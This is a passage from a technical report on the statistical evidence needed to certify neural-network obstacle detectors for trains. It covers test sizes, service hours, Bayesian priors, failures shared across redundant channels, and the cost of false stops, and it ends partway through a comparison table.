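Developers should normally base a safety claim on an independent test, because training-data bounds depend on the same sampling assumptions and training sets usually violate them more severely. Developers add edge cases by hand, balance the classes and include altered copies of the same image. Jiang and colleagues left altered copies out of their experiments and noted that examples are no longer i.i.d. when they are included. Only separate encounters with an obstacle count as examples, as in a test for missed obstacles.

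Scarce data weaken a training-data bound more than an independent test, because the bound divides the divergence by the number of training examples. Suppose a detector misses 2.8% of obstacles and has to meet the 4% limit that Peleska and colleagues consider sufficient for one of several combined detectors. An independent test needs about 750 obstacles to show at 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit. A PAC-Bayes bound with the same training error and a divergence of 5,144 nats needs about 2.5 million. A team with only 5,000 obstacles should therefore hold out 750 of them and train on the rest. The training-data bound could become the better choice for a much simpler classifier, or for one that starts from a good prior and needs only a small adjustment.

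It is more reasonable to use a bound or a sharpness measure for model selection, since a mistaken ranking reduces accuracy but does not invalidate the later test. Either can remove weak candidates early without using test data. A validation set usually does this better, so the measure is mainly useful when the team cannot set aside even a few hundred encounters for validation. The team can also divide δ among candidates fixed in advance and test them all on the final test set. For 1,000 candidates and a limit of 10⁻⁴, this takes only about 99,000 encounters.

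Training-data bounds are most promising when a network is retrained often, because every new version needs new evidence and the bound would provide some automatically. The installed network can serve as the centre of the prior, since the new recordings played no part in its training. If developers update it with a million newly recorded obstacles and the updated posterior misses none of them, they can certify a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ without a test, provided the posterior's divergence from the prior is at most 89 nats. However, if they hold out 30,000 of these obstacles, they can change the weights as much as they like and test the fixed network they will install. With only 100,000 new obstacles, the permitted divergence falls to about 0.6 nats, while the test still needs 30,000.

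## Adding service experience and prior evidence

Each obstacle a detector encounters in service counts as a test if somebody records whether the detector reported it. Simulation results or good experience with an earlier version may also give developers reason to trust the detector before its first test. However, service experience can establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour only if a large fleet runs the same software for years. Strong prior evidence can reduce the required experience to about a quarter, but a single failure or retraining the network can cancel most of that reduction.

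### What failure-free hours show

If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), and the zero-error rule becomes:

*T ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ λ*

Establishing a rate of λ takes about 3/λ failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 4.6/λ at 99%. If one failure occurs, the requirement at 95% rises to 4.7/λ hours.

Software is deterministic, so assuming a constant failure rate needs justification. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, justify it with a limit theorem. If a program contains many faults, and varying inputs trigger each one rarely and independently, the combined failures approach a Poisson process, with random arrivals at a constant rate. The distribution of inputs must also stay the same over time. A classifier may violate the independence condition, because one foggy week can trigger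 many of its errors.

A proven-in-use argument accepts a product because of its record in service rather than its development process. Braband and Schäbe give the required experience as 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. These figures are inconsistent, because the permitted failure rates differ by a factor of 1,000 but the hours by a factor of only 100. The table shows the hours needed at 95% confidence for the upper and lower limits of each SIL's failure-rate band.

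| Level | Hours for the least strict rate in the band | Hours for the strictest rate in the band |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the less strict column, as did Schäbe and Braband in 2015, who required 300,000 hours for SIL 1. According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, the table in IEC 61508 uses the stricter column and requires 30 million hours for SIL 2. The 2020 figure for SIL 1 therefore matches the stricter column, while the figure for SIL 4 matches the less strict one. One possible reason for the stricter column is that a component should use only about a tenth of the failure rate allowed for the whole safety function. An engineer who has already divided the THR can avoid choosing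 between the columns by using the classifier's own share. A share of 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour requires 43 million hours.

Some standards call for much less operating experience. Schäbe and Braband quote the 2003 edition of the railway standard EN 50129, whose recommendation for SIL 3 and SIL 4 includes one million hours of operation and at least two years of experience. At 95% confidence, one million failure-free hours support a rate of only 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. The automotive standard ISO 26262 requires 70% confidence, so 12 million failure-free hours are enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

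### Which hours count

Schäbe and Braband name three conditions for a proven-in-use argument:

- All units are similar and work in similar, typical environments. A unit with a corrected software fault usually counts as a different component.
- Operators can observe every failure, and they record all of them.
- Operators record how long each unit was in use, including any time out of service.

The radiation therapy machine Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without an incident before the first one, counting each treatment as an hour. The faults had been in the software from the start, but one of them needed an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, so most operators never triggered it. Even 50,000 hours without an incident only support an upper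 bound of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour on the hazard rate, which is six times too high for SIL 1.

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because it reused an Ariane 4 subsystem whose software could not handle the new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration. More flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem, since none of them would have reached that acceleration.

Researchers disagree about how similar the environments have to be. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. Their example is a program that stops performing its safety function when a rare combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If the combination never occurred in the recorded use but sometimes occurs in the new application, the program will fail there despite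 a perfect record, even though the two distributions differ in only one input.

For an obstacle detector, the hardest condition to meet is probably that someone notices every failure. Everyone notices a false alarm because it stops the train, but a missed deer that leaves the track in time may go unnoticed. If operators notice only a share *d* of the misses, the required hours increase by a factor of 1/*d*. With one miss in ten noticed, a THR of 10⁻⁷ takes 300 million hours instead of 30 million. A second sensor that records obstacles independently could considerably reduce the required hours.

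One of Ladkin's conditions is that a program's response depend only on its current input, not on what happened earlier. A fixed classifier meets this condition better than most software. A classifier that processes each image separately satisfies it, whereas an operating system that has run for months does not. If the software combines several images, it should start afresh for each obstacle.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

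Two 1993 papers showed that failure-free operation can prove little about the most critical systems. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued that testing would take far too long. Aviation, for example, limits catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and demonstrating this requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. They also showed that extrapolating from a falling failure rate during debugging doesn't avoid this problem. In slides also titled *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin (2016) writes that the data for flight control would therefore have to cover the operational lifetime of a whole fleet.

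Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a perfect record says about the future. Suppose an assessor considers all failure rates equally plausible beforehand. After *T* failure-free hours, the probability that the system survives another *t* hours is:

*P(no failure in the next t hours) = T ÷ (T + t)*

For *t* = *T* this is one half. A detector that has run for 30 million hours without a failure has an even chance of completing the next 30 million without one, and a 99% chance of completing the next 300,000. A much stronger claim must come from what the assessor knew before the record began. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

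In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur and the true rate is 20% below the human one, proving the difference takes about 5 billion miles. A large commercial fleet could cover such distances much faster, but an authority approving the cars needs the evidence before the fleet is on the road.

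### Adding prior beliefs

Bayesian assessment treats the unknown error probability as a random quantity. The assessor describes it with a prior distribution, which gives each possible value a weight, then multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed test results if that value were true. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives the posterior distribution, from which the assessor can calculate the probability that the classifier meets its limit. Unlike in the zero-error rule, 95% confidence here means that the assessor considers it 95% probable that the classifier meets the limit.

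The choice of prior has a large effect when tests reveal no errors, even between two standard priors that use no knowledge of the detector. For a limit of 10⁻⁴, a uniform prior, which gives equal weight to all error probabilities from 0 to 1, requires almost exactly the 30,000 encounters that the zero-error rule requires. The Jeffreys prior requires only about 19,200.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this arbitrary choice. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that agrees with them but leads to the lowest confidence in the claim. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor gives two beliefs:

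1. With probability θ, the error probability is at most ε, the target that the developers tried to reach.
2. The error probability is certainly not below some very small value, because even a perfect design can suffer a hardware failure.

For a test without errors, the worst prior has only two possible values. It puts the weight θ at ε, the worst value that still meets the target, and the remaining weight just above the claimed limit *p*, where an unacceptable classifier is hardest to detect. To reach confidence *c*, the number of error-free encounters must then be:

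*n ≥ ln[ ((1 − θ) ÷ θ) · (c ÷ (1 − c)) ] ÷ (p − ε)*

Suppose a detector is allowed to miss one obstacle in 10,000, its developers aimed for one in 100,000, and the assessor is 80% confident that they succeeded. The logarithm is ln(0.25 × 19) = 1.56, and dividing it by 0.00009 gives about 17,300 encounters. As a check, a detector at the target would pass that many encounters without a miss with probability 0.841, and one at the limit with probability 0.177. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 0.8 × 0.841 = 0.673 and 0.2 × 0.177 = 0.035, and the first product is 95% of their sum.

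| Prior confidence that the target is met | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor whose prior confidence is below about 56% needs more encounters than the zero-error rule requires. In the last row, the assessor already has the required confidence and learns nothing from a test, so that confidence depends entirely on the evidence for the prior.

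Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. If the assessor is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With a prior confidence of 10%, the required distance rises to 476 million miles. The strong prior would need support from simulations or from a simple, separately verified safety system that can stop the car. Zhao and colleagues also suggest checking how many similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be as good as expected. Hardly any such record exists for learned classifiers, which makes 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement hard to justify.

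Assessors of conventional software can sometimes assign a probability to its being free of faults. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that this is reasonable for machine-learning models, because testers find errors in them too easily. The prior for a classifier therefore has to be about a low error probability rather than freedom from faults. If ε is the lowest error probability in which the assessor has any prior belief, CBI cannot support a claim below ε, however many tests are run.

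One miss can more than cancel the advantage of a good prior. In the example with 80% prior confidence, suppose the assessor is also certain that the error probability is at least 10⁻⁶. After one miss, the detector needs about 62,300 encounters in total to regain 95% confidence, whereas the exact binomial limit requires 47,400. If the minimum is 10⁻⁹, the detector needs about 131,000. Under the worst prior, a good detector would now almost never miss, so a single miss is strong evidence that the detector is not good.

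The same effect appears for cars. For one death and a claimed rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, Zhao and colleagues calculate that CBI requires 3.88 billion miles, about 16 times the classical result of 243 million they compare it with. However, the classical result is the distance needed to show only that cars with this true rate are safer than human drivers, which is a weaker claim. The exact limit for the same claim as CBI requires about 1.15 billion miles, so CBI is about 3.4 times stricter here.

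### When the record omits the kind of error

An operator's log may record that a classifier failed without recording whether it missed something or raised a false alarm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) calculates how much this omission can distort an assessment. Its example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. *P* is the probability per classification of a false positive (an unnecessary intervention), and *Q* is the probability per classification of a false negative (a missed danger). The assessor wants to support a claimed upper limit on *P* + *Q*.

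Four theorems cover the combinations of two kinds of service record and two kinds of prior belief. The record either counts the two kinds of error separately or gives only their total. The assessor is certain either that the sum of the error probabilities, *P* + *Q*, exceeds some minimum or that each probability does. In every case, the assessor also has some prior confidence that the developers met their accuracy target. The numerical examples use 90% confidence in a total error probability of at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind of error.

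All four theorems require the same number of classifications until the classifier makes its first error, after which the numbers differ. Suppose that error comes after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications. If the record doesn't identify the kind of error, about 10¹⁰ further correct classifications restore the assessor's confidence. If the record does identify it and the assessor has a minimum for each kind, about 10¹³ are needed. If the assessor instead has a minimum only for the sum, no finite number is enough.

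The reason is again the worst prior. Suppose the error was a false positive. An assessor who knows this has to consider that a good version of this classifier might make only false negatives. In that case, the false positive shows that the classifier is a bad one. An assessor who knows only that some error occurred cannot infer this and remains more confident. A method that is conservative for the information it receives can therefore be too optimistic when the record is incomplete. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible division of the errors into false positives and false negatives, and using the lowest.

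The infinite requirement follows from an extreme assumption. Development tests will often contradict it by showing errors of both kinds, but the assessor must still justify being certain of a minimum for each kind, and there is no obvious way to do that for a value such as 10⁻¹⁵. The example log in the study is synthetic, the theorems assume that every label is correct, and Salako and Muhammad don't connect their limits to a hazard rate. As with the MNIST network, an engineer would also have to convert the limit for all inputs into one for inputs that show an obstacle.

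Salako and Muhammad also examine the i.i.d. assumption. The assessor gives it a weight η between 0 and 1, and gives the rest to a model in which the result of one classification can influence the next. In their example, the claimed limit is 10⁻² and the developers' target is 10⁻⁴. With η = 1, each further correct classification increases confidence in the claim. With any smaller η, confidence first rises, then falls, and eventually approaches zero, even though the classifier never makes an error. The closer η is to 1, the longer confidence agrees with the η = 1 result.

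This fall occurs because a classifier with a small, constant error probability should make an error at some point. An extremely long perfect record therefore fits better with a classifier that makes its errors in clusters and has so far met only easy conditions, such as a detector that has operated through a dry summer without fog. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an earlier study by Salako and Zhao, shows that after some failures, confidence in a bound can instead grow towards certainty. For a railway detector, records from several seasons and lines address the doubt about easy conditions better than more hours under the same conditions.

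### Weighting the evidence by the conditions of use

Zhao, Dong, Huang and colleagues developed reliability models that estimate a classifier's error probability from its operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, such that all inputs in one cell should have the same correct label. For each cell they estimate the frequency of use, *Wᵢ*, and the error probability, *pᵢ*, for instance by testing many slightly altered versions of an image. The overall error probability is then:

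*error probability = Σ Wᵢ · pᵢ*

As Bensalem and colleagues point out, an error weighted in this way equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. But images have far too many dimensions for anyone to test every cell. Testing altered versions of an image also shows only how stable the classifier is near that image, and real obstacles may differ from it in other ways.

Like the image classes in the coupon collector test, cells don't reduce the number of tests for a fixed set of conditions. If every cell passes *nᵢ* independent tests without an error, the zero-error rule extends to:

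*error probability ≤ ln(1/δ) · (largest value of Wᵢ ÷ nᵢ)*

The cells become useful when the detector moves to another line. Suppose a detector has passed 30,000 encounters without a miss on the inland line from the toy example, where 0.8% of obstacles appear on foggy days and 0.2% on foggy nights. Its record then includes only 240 encounters on foggy days and 60 on foggy nights. On the coastal line these conditions make up 15% and 5% of encounters, so the largest ratio of coastal share to recorded encounters is 0.05 ÷ 60. The upper limit rises from 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻³.

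To bring it back to 10⁻⁴, the developers need 4,260 more encounters on foggy days and 1,440 on foggy nights. That is 5,700 new encounters instead of 30,000, because the evidence from clear weather remains valid. The calculation assumes that fog on the coast is no harder for the detector than fog inland, and that the shares of fog are correct.

### After retraining

Retraining a classifier changes the numerical weights on which all its outputs depend. The new version may recognise obstacles that the old one missed, but miss others that the old one recognised. Under the strict rule of Schäbe and Braband, it is a different component, and its count of failure-free hours starts at zero. Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their results to periods between significant software updates.

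The same question arises when developers correct a fault after a failed test, and Littlewood and Wright examine how long the next test should be. For a limit of 10⁻⁴, an assessor who fully trusts the correction could ask for 30,000 new encounters without a miss. An assessor who doesn't trust it at all must still count the old miss, and the old and new encounters together must reach 47,400. Using the second figure also means assuming that the correction made nothing worse, which is harder to justify for a retrained network than for a corrected line of code.

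CBI can count the old version's record as partial evidence for the new version. Zhao and colleagues add φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If φ is 1, the new version needs no further miles. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million, and if φ is 0.8, about 170 million. In the last case, a longer record for the old version can increase the distance required, because an extremely good record makes it more likely that the old version was better than the new one.

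For the obstacle detector with 17,300 flawless encounters and 80% prior confidence, the same formula requires about 2,900 new encounters if φ is 0.99 and 10,500 if φ is 0.95. If φ is below about 0.89, the assessor would do better to ignore the old record and assess the new version on its own, provided that the 80% prior confidence also applies to the new version.

After developers retrain a classifier, recordings from earlier service remain more useful than the count of service hours. If the trains stored the images of every obstacle they met, developers can run the retrained classifier on those images and count its misses. This works because the classifier's answers don't affect which images the camera recorded, at least up to the moment when the train would have braked. Developers must not have used these recordings for training, and each further version they test on them requires a share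 of δ. A railway that expects to retrain its detector should therefore store complete encounters from the first day of service and reserve some for testing.

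## Using several channels, and how far their errors coincide

Gleirscher and colleagues thought in 2023 that a single detector could at best miss 2% of obstacles, which gives a hazard rate far above their THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Redundancy could in theory bring the rate down to the THR. If two detectors each miss 2% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 2,500 encounters, and six such detectors all miss it about once in 16 billion. But detectors tend to fail together in haze, at dusk or in front of an unfamiliar object, and even a tiny share of common misses cancels most of the benefit.

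### Six channels for one train

The freight-train detector of Gleirscher and colleagues has three modules, each with two channels. A channel consists of a camera and the software that analyses its images. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional, hand-coded image processing. Both channels could instead use neural networks that are trained differently. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and they exchange no data.

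A voter combines the two answers by the 2oo2 rule, so the module reports a clear track only if both channels do, and an obstacle if either does. If the channels disagree for long, the voter also reports a fault. Another voter applies the 3oo3 rule to the modules and brakes the train as soon as they disagree. Unless a voter fails, the hazard therefore occurs only if all six channels miss the obstacle. Many engineers would call this arrangement "one out of three", because one working module is enough to stop the train.

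Gleirscher and colleagues calculate a module's miss probability by modelling the module as a continuous-time Markov chain, which moves between states at rates that depend only on the current state. Each run begins with an obstacle or a degraded image. The channels then record the image, analyse it and send their answers to the voter, and at each step the model branches into correct and faulty behaviour. If a channel analyses images at speed λ and misses an obstacle with probability *p*, the faulty branch has rate *p*λ and the correct branch has rate (1 − *p*)λ. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all paths that end with "no obstacle" and no fault report.

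This calculation keeps the two channels' miss probabilities as symbols, so engineers can insert measured values into the resulting formula later. Hardware faults contribute so little that the formula is nearly the product of the two miss probabilities. Engineers can't use the model to check whether multiplying them is correct, because it draws each channel's error separately and so assumes the errors are independent.

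The hazard rate then follows in four steps:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles, a probability of 0.04.
2. Both channels of a module miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
3. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
4. At two demands in 24 hours, the hazard rate is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is nearly 300 times lower than the THR. With six independent channels, the system would still just about meet the THR even if each channel missed 10% of obstacles.

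The preprint gives the hazard rate of a single module as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although its inputs, 0.0016 × 2/24, give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Peleska and colleagues give the correct figure in their later report. The lower figure may come from a model in which only half of the demands are obstacles and the rest are degraded images that the cameras recognise. That would also explain why, when each channel misses 10%, the preprint's highest miss probability for a module is 0.005 rather than 0.01, the product of the two. The result for the whole system is unaffected because it uses 0.0016.

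The calculation covers one processing cycle per demand, while Peleska and colleagues assume ten cycles per second. A single detection stops the train, so a miss is dangerous only if it lasts until it is too late to brake. The value of 0.04 must therefore describe whole encounters.

### How many misses the modules may share

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several channels at once. Engineers often describe such failures by a factor β, which here is the share of one module's misses that a common cause extends to the other two modules. The hazard rate is then approximately:

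*hazard rate ≈ β × 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ + 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour*

β, the fraction of misses that the modules share, must stay below about 0.00075, or about one in 1,300, to meet the THR. If they share 1% of their misses, the hazard rate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the THR and about 4,000 times the calculated figure.

Gleirscher and colleagues name bad weather as the one common cause that the channels cannot avoid. They expect the cameras to detect it, because dense fog produces a series of identical images without shapes, and a snowstorm produces white noise. At least one channel should then report a fault and stop the train. This argument is reasonable when the weather blocks the camera's view completely, but it doesn't cover light haze, rain or low sun, in which the track remains visible but a grey branch on it does not.

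The channels also share the voters. Peleska and colleagues assume that engineers develop them to SIL 4 rules, and acknowledge that adding modules does not reduce the voters' dangerous faults. They leave a redundant voter to future work.

Testing β by counting misses takes as many encounters as testing the whole system. To show at 95% confidence that β is below 0.00075, the zero-error rule requires about 4,000 misses by one module, none of which the other two share. A module that misses 0.16% of obstacles needs 2.5 million encounters to produce that many. A single detector would need the same number of encounters to show that it meets the THR. Redundancy can greatly reduce the hazard rate, but developers can prove that reduction with a smaller test only if they have another reason to believe that the modules fail independently.

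### Why separate development does not make errors independent

Software engineers faced this problem decades before learned classifiers, when they had separate teams write programs to the same specification in the hope that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independent failures should not be expected.

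They imagine the whole population of programs that programmers might write to a specification. For each input *x*, a number θ(*x*) gives the share of these programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. A customer who picks two programs at random has picked them independently, so on a given input both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs in use gives:

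*P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ*

The first term on the right is the probability under independence. The variance is zero if every input that occurs is equally difficult, and positive otherwise. So if some of these inputs are harder than others, two separately developed programs fail together more often than they would under independence.

The same argument applies to networks if the population is all the networks a team might have trained for the task, with different starting weights and data samples. Nearly all of them would find a lorry at noon easy to detect, but most would have difficulty with a dark branch at dusk. Suppose that 1% of obstacles appear in difficult conditions, where each channel has a 50% chance of missing them, and that each channel still misses 4% of obstacles overall. The table treats all channels as draws from one population and compares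 this case with one where their misses are independent.

| Channels | All miss, if independent | All miss, with 1% difficult obstacles | Hazard rate per hour, with 1% difficult obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0037 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

With six channels, the hazard rate is about 130 times the THR. The fifth and sixth channels together reduce it by only a factor of four, because each channel misses a difficult obstacle half the time. For the system to meet the THR, no more than one obstacle in 13,000 could be this difficult.

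Eckhardt and Lee analysed majority voting, under which extra versions can make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it 65% of the time. The 3oo3 rule avoids this problem because an additional channel can only increase the chance of detecting the obstacle.

Experiments by Knight and Leveson in 1986 and by Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues in 1991 found that program versions tended to fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews this research and concludes that diverse versions are clearly more reliable than a single one, but that nobody can assume they fail independently. An assessor has to determine how dependent the versions are, which the review describes as hard. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* also rules out the simple probability models that have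 had some success with hardware.

Hardware failures can be correlated too. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* builds on a model by Hughes in which components are more likely to fail in some operating environments than in others. If the environment varies, identical components fail together more often than independence predicts, for the same mathematical reason.

### When different methods help

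The result changes if the channels use deliberately different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to this case, known as forced diversity. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

*P(both fail) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B*

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose half of all obstacles appear by day and half by night. A neural channel misses 8% at night and none by day, while a conventional channel misses 8% by day and none at night. Each misses 4% overall, yet they never miss the same obstacle. If both channels missed 8% at night and none by day, and their misses at night were independent, they would jointly miss 0.32% of all obstacles. That is twice the 0.16% expected if their misses were independent overall.

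This is a good argument for pairing a neural channel with a conventional one in each module. The full design has three such modules. Different training data and software make them less alike, but all three use cameras and look for obstacles by the same two general methods. The argument for forced diversity is therefore weaker between modules than within one, yet the step from 0.0016 to 0.0016³ depends on the modules failing independently.

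A team can't determine from theory how diverse its versions are. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to distribute methods among versions for certain systems in which one correct version is enough. For systems that need two correct versions out of three, they found no simple rule whose conditions engineers could verify in practice.

### What the pixel test can show

Gleirscher and colleagues do not simply assume that the two channels of a module are independent. They propose to test it, using an algorithm by Sun and colleagues that finds a small set of pixels responsible for a classification:

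1. Run both channels on the same images in the same order.
2. For each image and channel, mark the essential pixels in a grid of zeros and ones.
3. Use a chi-squared test to check whether the two series of grids are independent. The test compares how often combinations of values occur with how often they would occur by chance.
4. If the test indicates dependence, retrain the network on different data or change its layout.

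If the test indicates no dependence, they conclude that the channels' misses are independent and multiply the miss probabilities. This doesn't follow, because the positions of the pixels a channel relies on don't determine whether its answer is right. Two channels can rely on unrelated pixels and still both overlook a branch in light haze, because the haze has removed the contrast they both need.

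The test may also reject good designs. If an obstacle appears on the left of one image and on the right of the next, two good detectors should both rely on pixels on the left in the first image and on the right in the second. Their grids will be strongly dependent because both detectors work. A pair might pass because one channel relies on irrelevant parts of the image.

Even a test that used the misses themselves would be too weak to establish independence. A non-significant result means only that the sample contained too little evidence of dependence. Among 10,000 obstacles, a module with a miss probability of 0.0016 misses about 16. If the modules share 5% of their misses, the hazard rate would be about 67 times the THR, but the expected number of shared misses is only 0.8, and the chance that the sample contains none is about 45%. Testing channels in pairs is also not enough, because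 events can be independent in every pair without being independent as a whole.

Counting joint misses is still more useful than comparing pixels. If each channel of a module misses 4% of 10,000 obstacles, we would expect about 16 joint misses if the channels were independent, but 37 in the example with 1% difficult obstacles. A test of this size would probably reveal the difference. Developers could also treat the module as a single detector. If it missed 16 of the 10,000 obstacles, the upper limit on its miss probability at 95% confidence would be about 0.0024, however dependent its two channels are. Developers would then only have to assume that the three modules are independent, which a test of this size can't confirm.

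### A simple checker

Engineers can add a simple conventional device instead of more classifiers, and let it overrule the classifier. For example, a checker could measure the distance to objects with LiDAR and brake the train if anything above a certain height stands between the rails. The classifier might recognise more kinds of obstacle at a greater distance, but it could not cancel the checker's command to brake.

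The main advantage of such a checker is that engineers can specify it completely, which they cannot do for a classifier. They can state the obstacle height, width and distance at which it must respond, review the code against these values, and test each limit. The hazard calculation can therefore rely mostly on the checker for obstacles within its specification. The checker still has blind spots, such as thin cables and surfaces that reflect little laser light, and a classifier may fail on some of the same objects.

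The calculation therefore needs a conditional probability:

*P(both miss) = P(classifier misses) × P(checker misses, given that the classifier missed)*

At the demand rate of Gleirscher and colleagues, a classifier that misses 4% of obstacles would need a checker that misses at most 3 in 100,000 of the obstacles the classifier misses. If dangerous objects appear only once in 27,000 hours, as in the Serbian survey, the checker could miss about 7% of them. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about 45 classifier misses, all caught by the checker, and developers would need roughly 1,100 encounters to collect that many. The checker's overall success rate can't replace this test, because the obstacles that the classifier misses may be unusually difficult for the checker too.

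Conventional software has long used a related design called a recovery block. One program computes a result, an acceptance test examines it, and a different program takes over if the result fails. *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1990) models a recovery block with two programs and an acceptance test alongside a system with three versions and a voter. The design works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A program can easily check that a list is in order, but a device has to look for obstacles itself to check the answer "clear track".

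### Different sensors

A sensor that works on a different physical principle removes some common causes. Darkness and poor colour contrast affect every ordinary camera, but LiDAR supplies its own light, and radar doesn't depend on visible light. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding both, with each unit shutting itself off when it detects a fault. Their calculation covers only cameras, so each new type of sensor would need its own miss probability and evidence about which obstacles both it and the cameras miss. Heavy snow can impair both LiDAR and cameras, and a bend hides the track from every sensor on the train.

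Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) shows how such sensors differed in tests where trains parked themselves without a driver. In static trials in a shunting yard, by day and in good visibility, the perception system detected people at about 50 to 70 metres and trains or buffer stops at 70 to 90 metres. The stereo camera's distance errors stayed below roughly 10% up to 100 metres, while LiDAR was accurate to within one metre over the same range.

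These ranges may be adequate for slow movements in a yard. At 120 km/h, the highest speed in the freight-train study, a train covers 70 metres in about two seconds, which is far too little time to stop. If no sensor can detect a person at the necessary distance, adding more sensors with the same range does not help. The independence calculation does not account for this problem, because it uses a miss probability that is valid only when the range is sufficient.

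### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain when it is too uncertain about an image, and the control system can treat the abstention as a detected obstacle. Abstention reduces common misses in a way that additional channels do not, because it removes the difficult inputs on which the channels fail together. In the example with 1% difficult obstacles, the six-channel system would meet the THR if abstention stopped the train for about 99.2% of them.

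One possible signal for abstaining is the network's own output. A typical classifier gives each class a score, with the scores adding up to one, and Peleska and colleagues suggest that nearly equal scores indicate uncertainty. This method doesn't help when a network gives a wrong answer a high score. Several networks trained on similar data may all give "track" a high score for the same unfamiliar object. Measurements that do not depend on the network, such as image contrast or visible distance, can provide a second reason to abstain. Developers have to test the abstention rule on obstacles, because a rule that detects fog is useful only if it also detects the lighter haze in which the classifier begins to miss them.

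The driverless yard tests that Europe's Rail describes included a rule of this kind. When the perception system reported a fault, the train applied its full service brake and could not move again until conditions recovered.

### The cost in false stops

Each channel that can stop the train when it detects an obstacle can also stop it by mistake. With six channels and independent false alarms, the train stops by mistake nearly six times as often as with one. Suppose each channel analyses ten images per second and raises a false alarm on one in a million. One channel then stops the train about every 28 hours of running, and six stop it about every five hours. For six channels together to cause only one false stop in 1,000 hours, each could raise a false alarm on no more than about one image in 200 million. False alarms often come in groups, for instance when a shadow stays in view for several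 seconds, so the number of separate stops would be lower.

The next table compares the possible arrangements, assuming that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that there are two demands every 24 hours. The third column shows the results if all the channels share 1% of their misses.

| Arrangement | Hazard rate per hour, if independent | Hazard rate per hour, with 1% shared misses | Channels that can stop the train alone |
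|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | not applicable | 1 |
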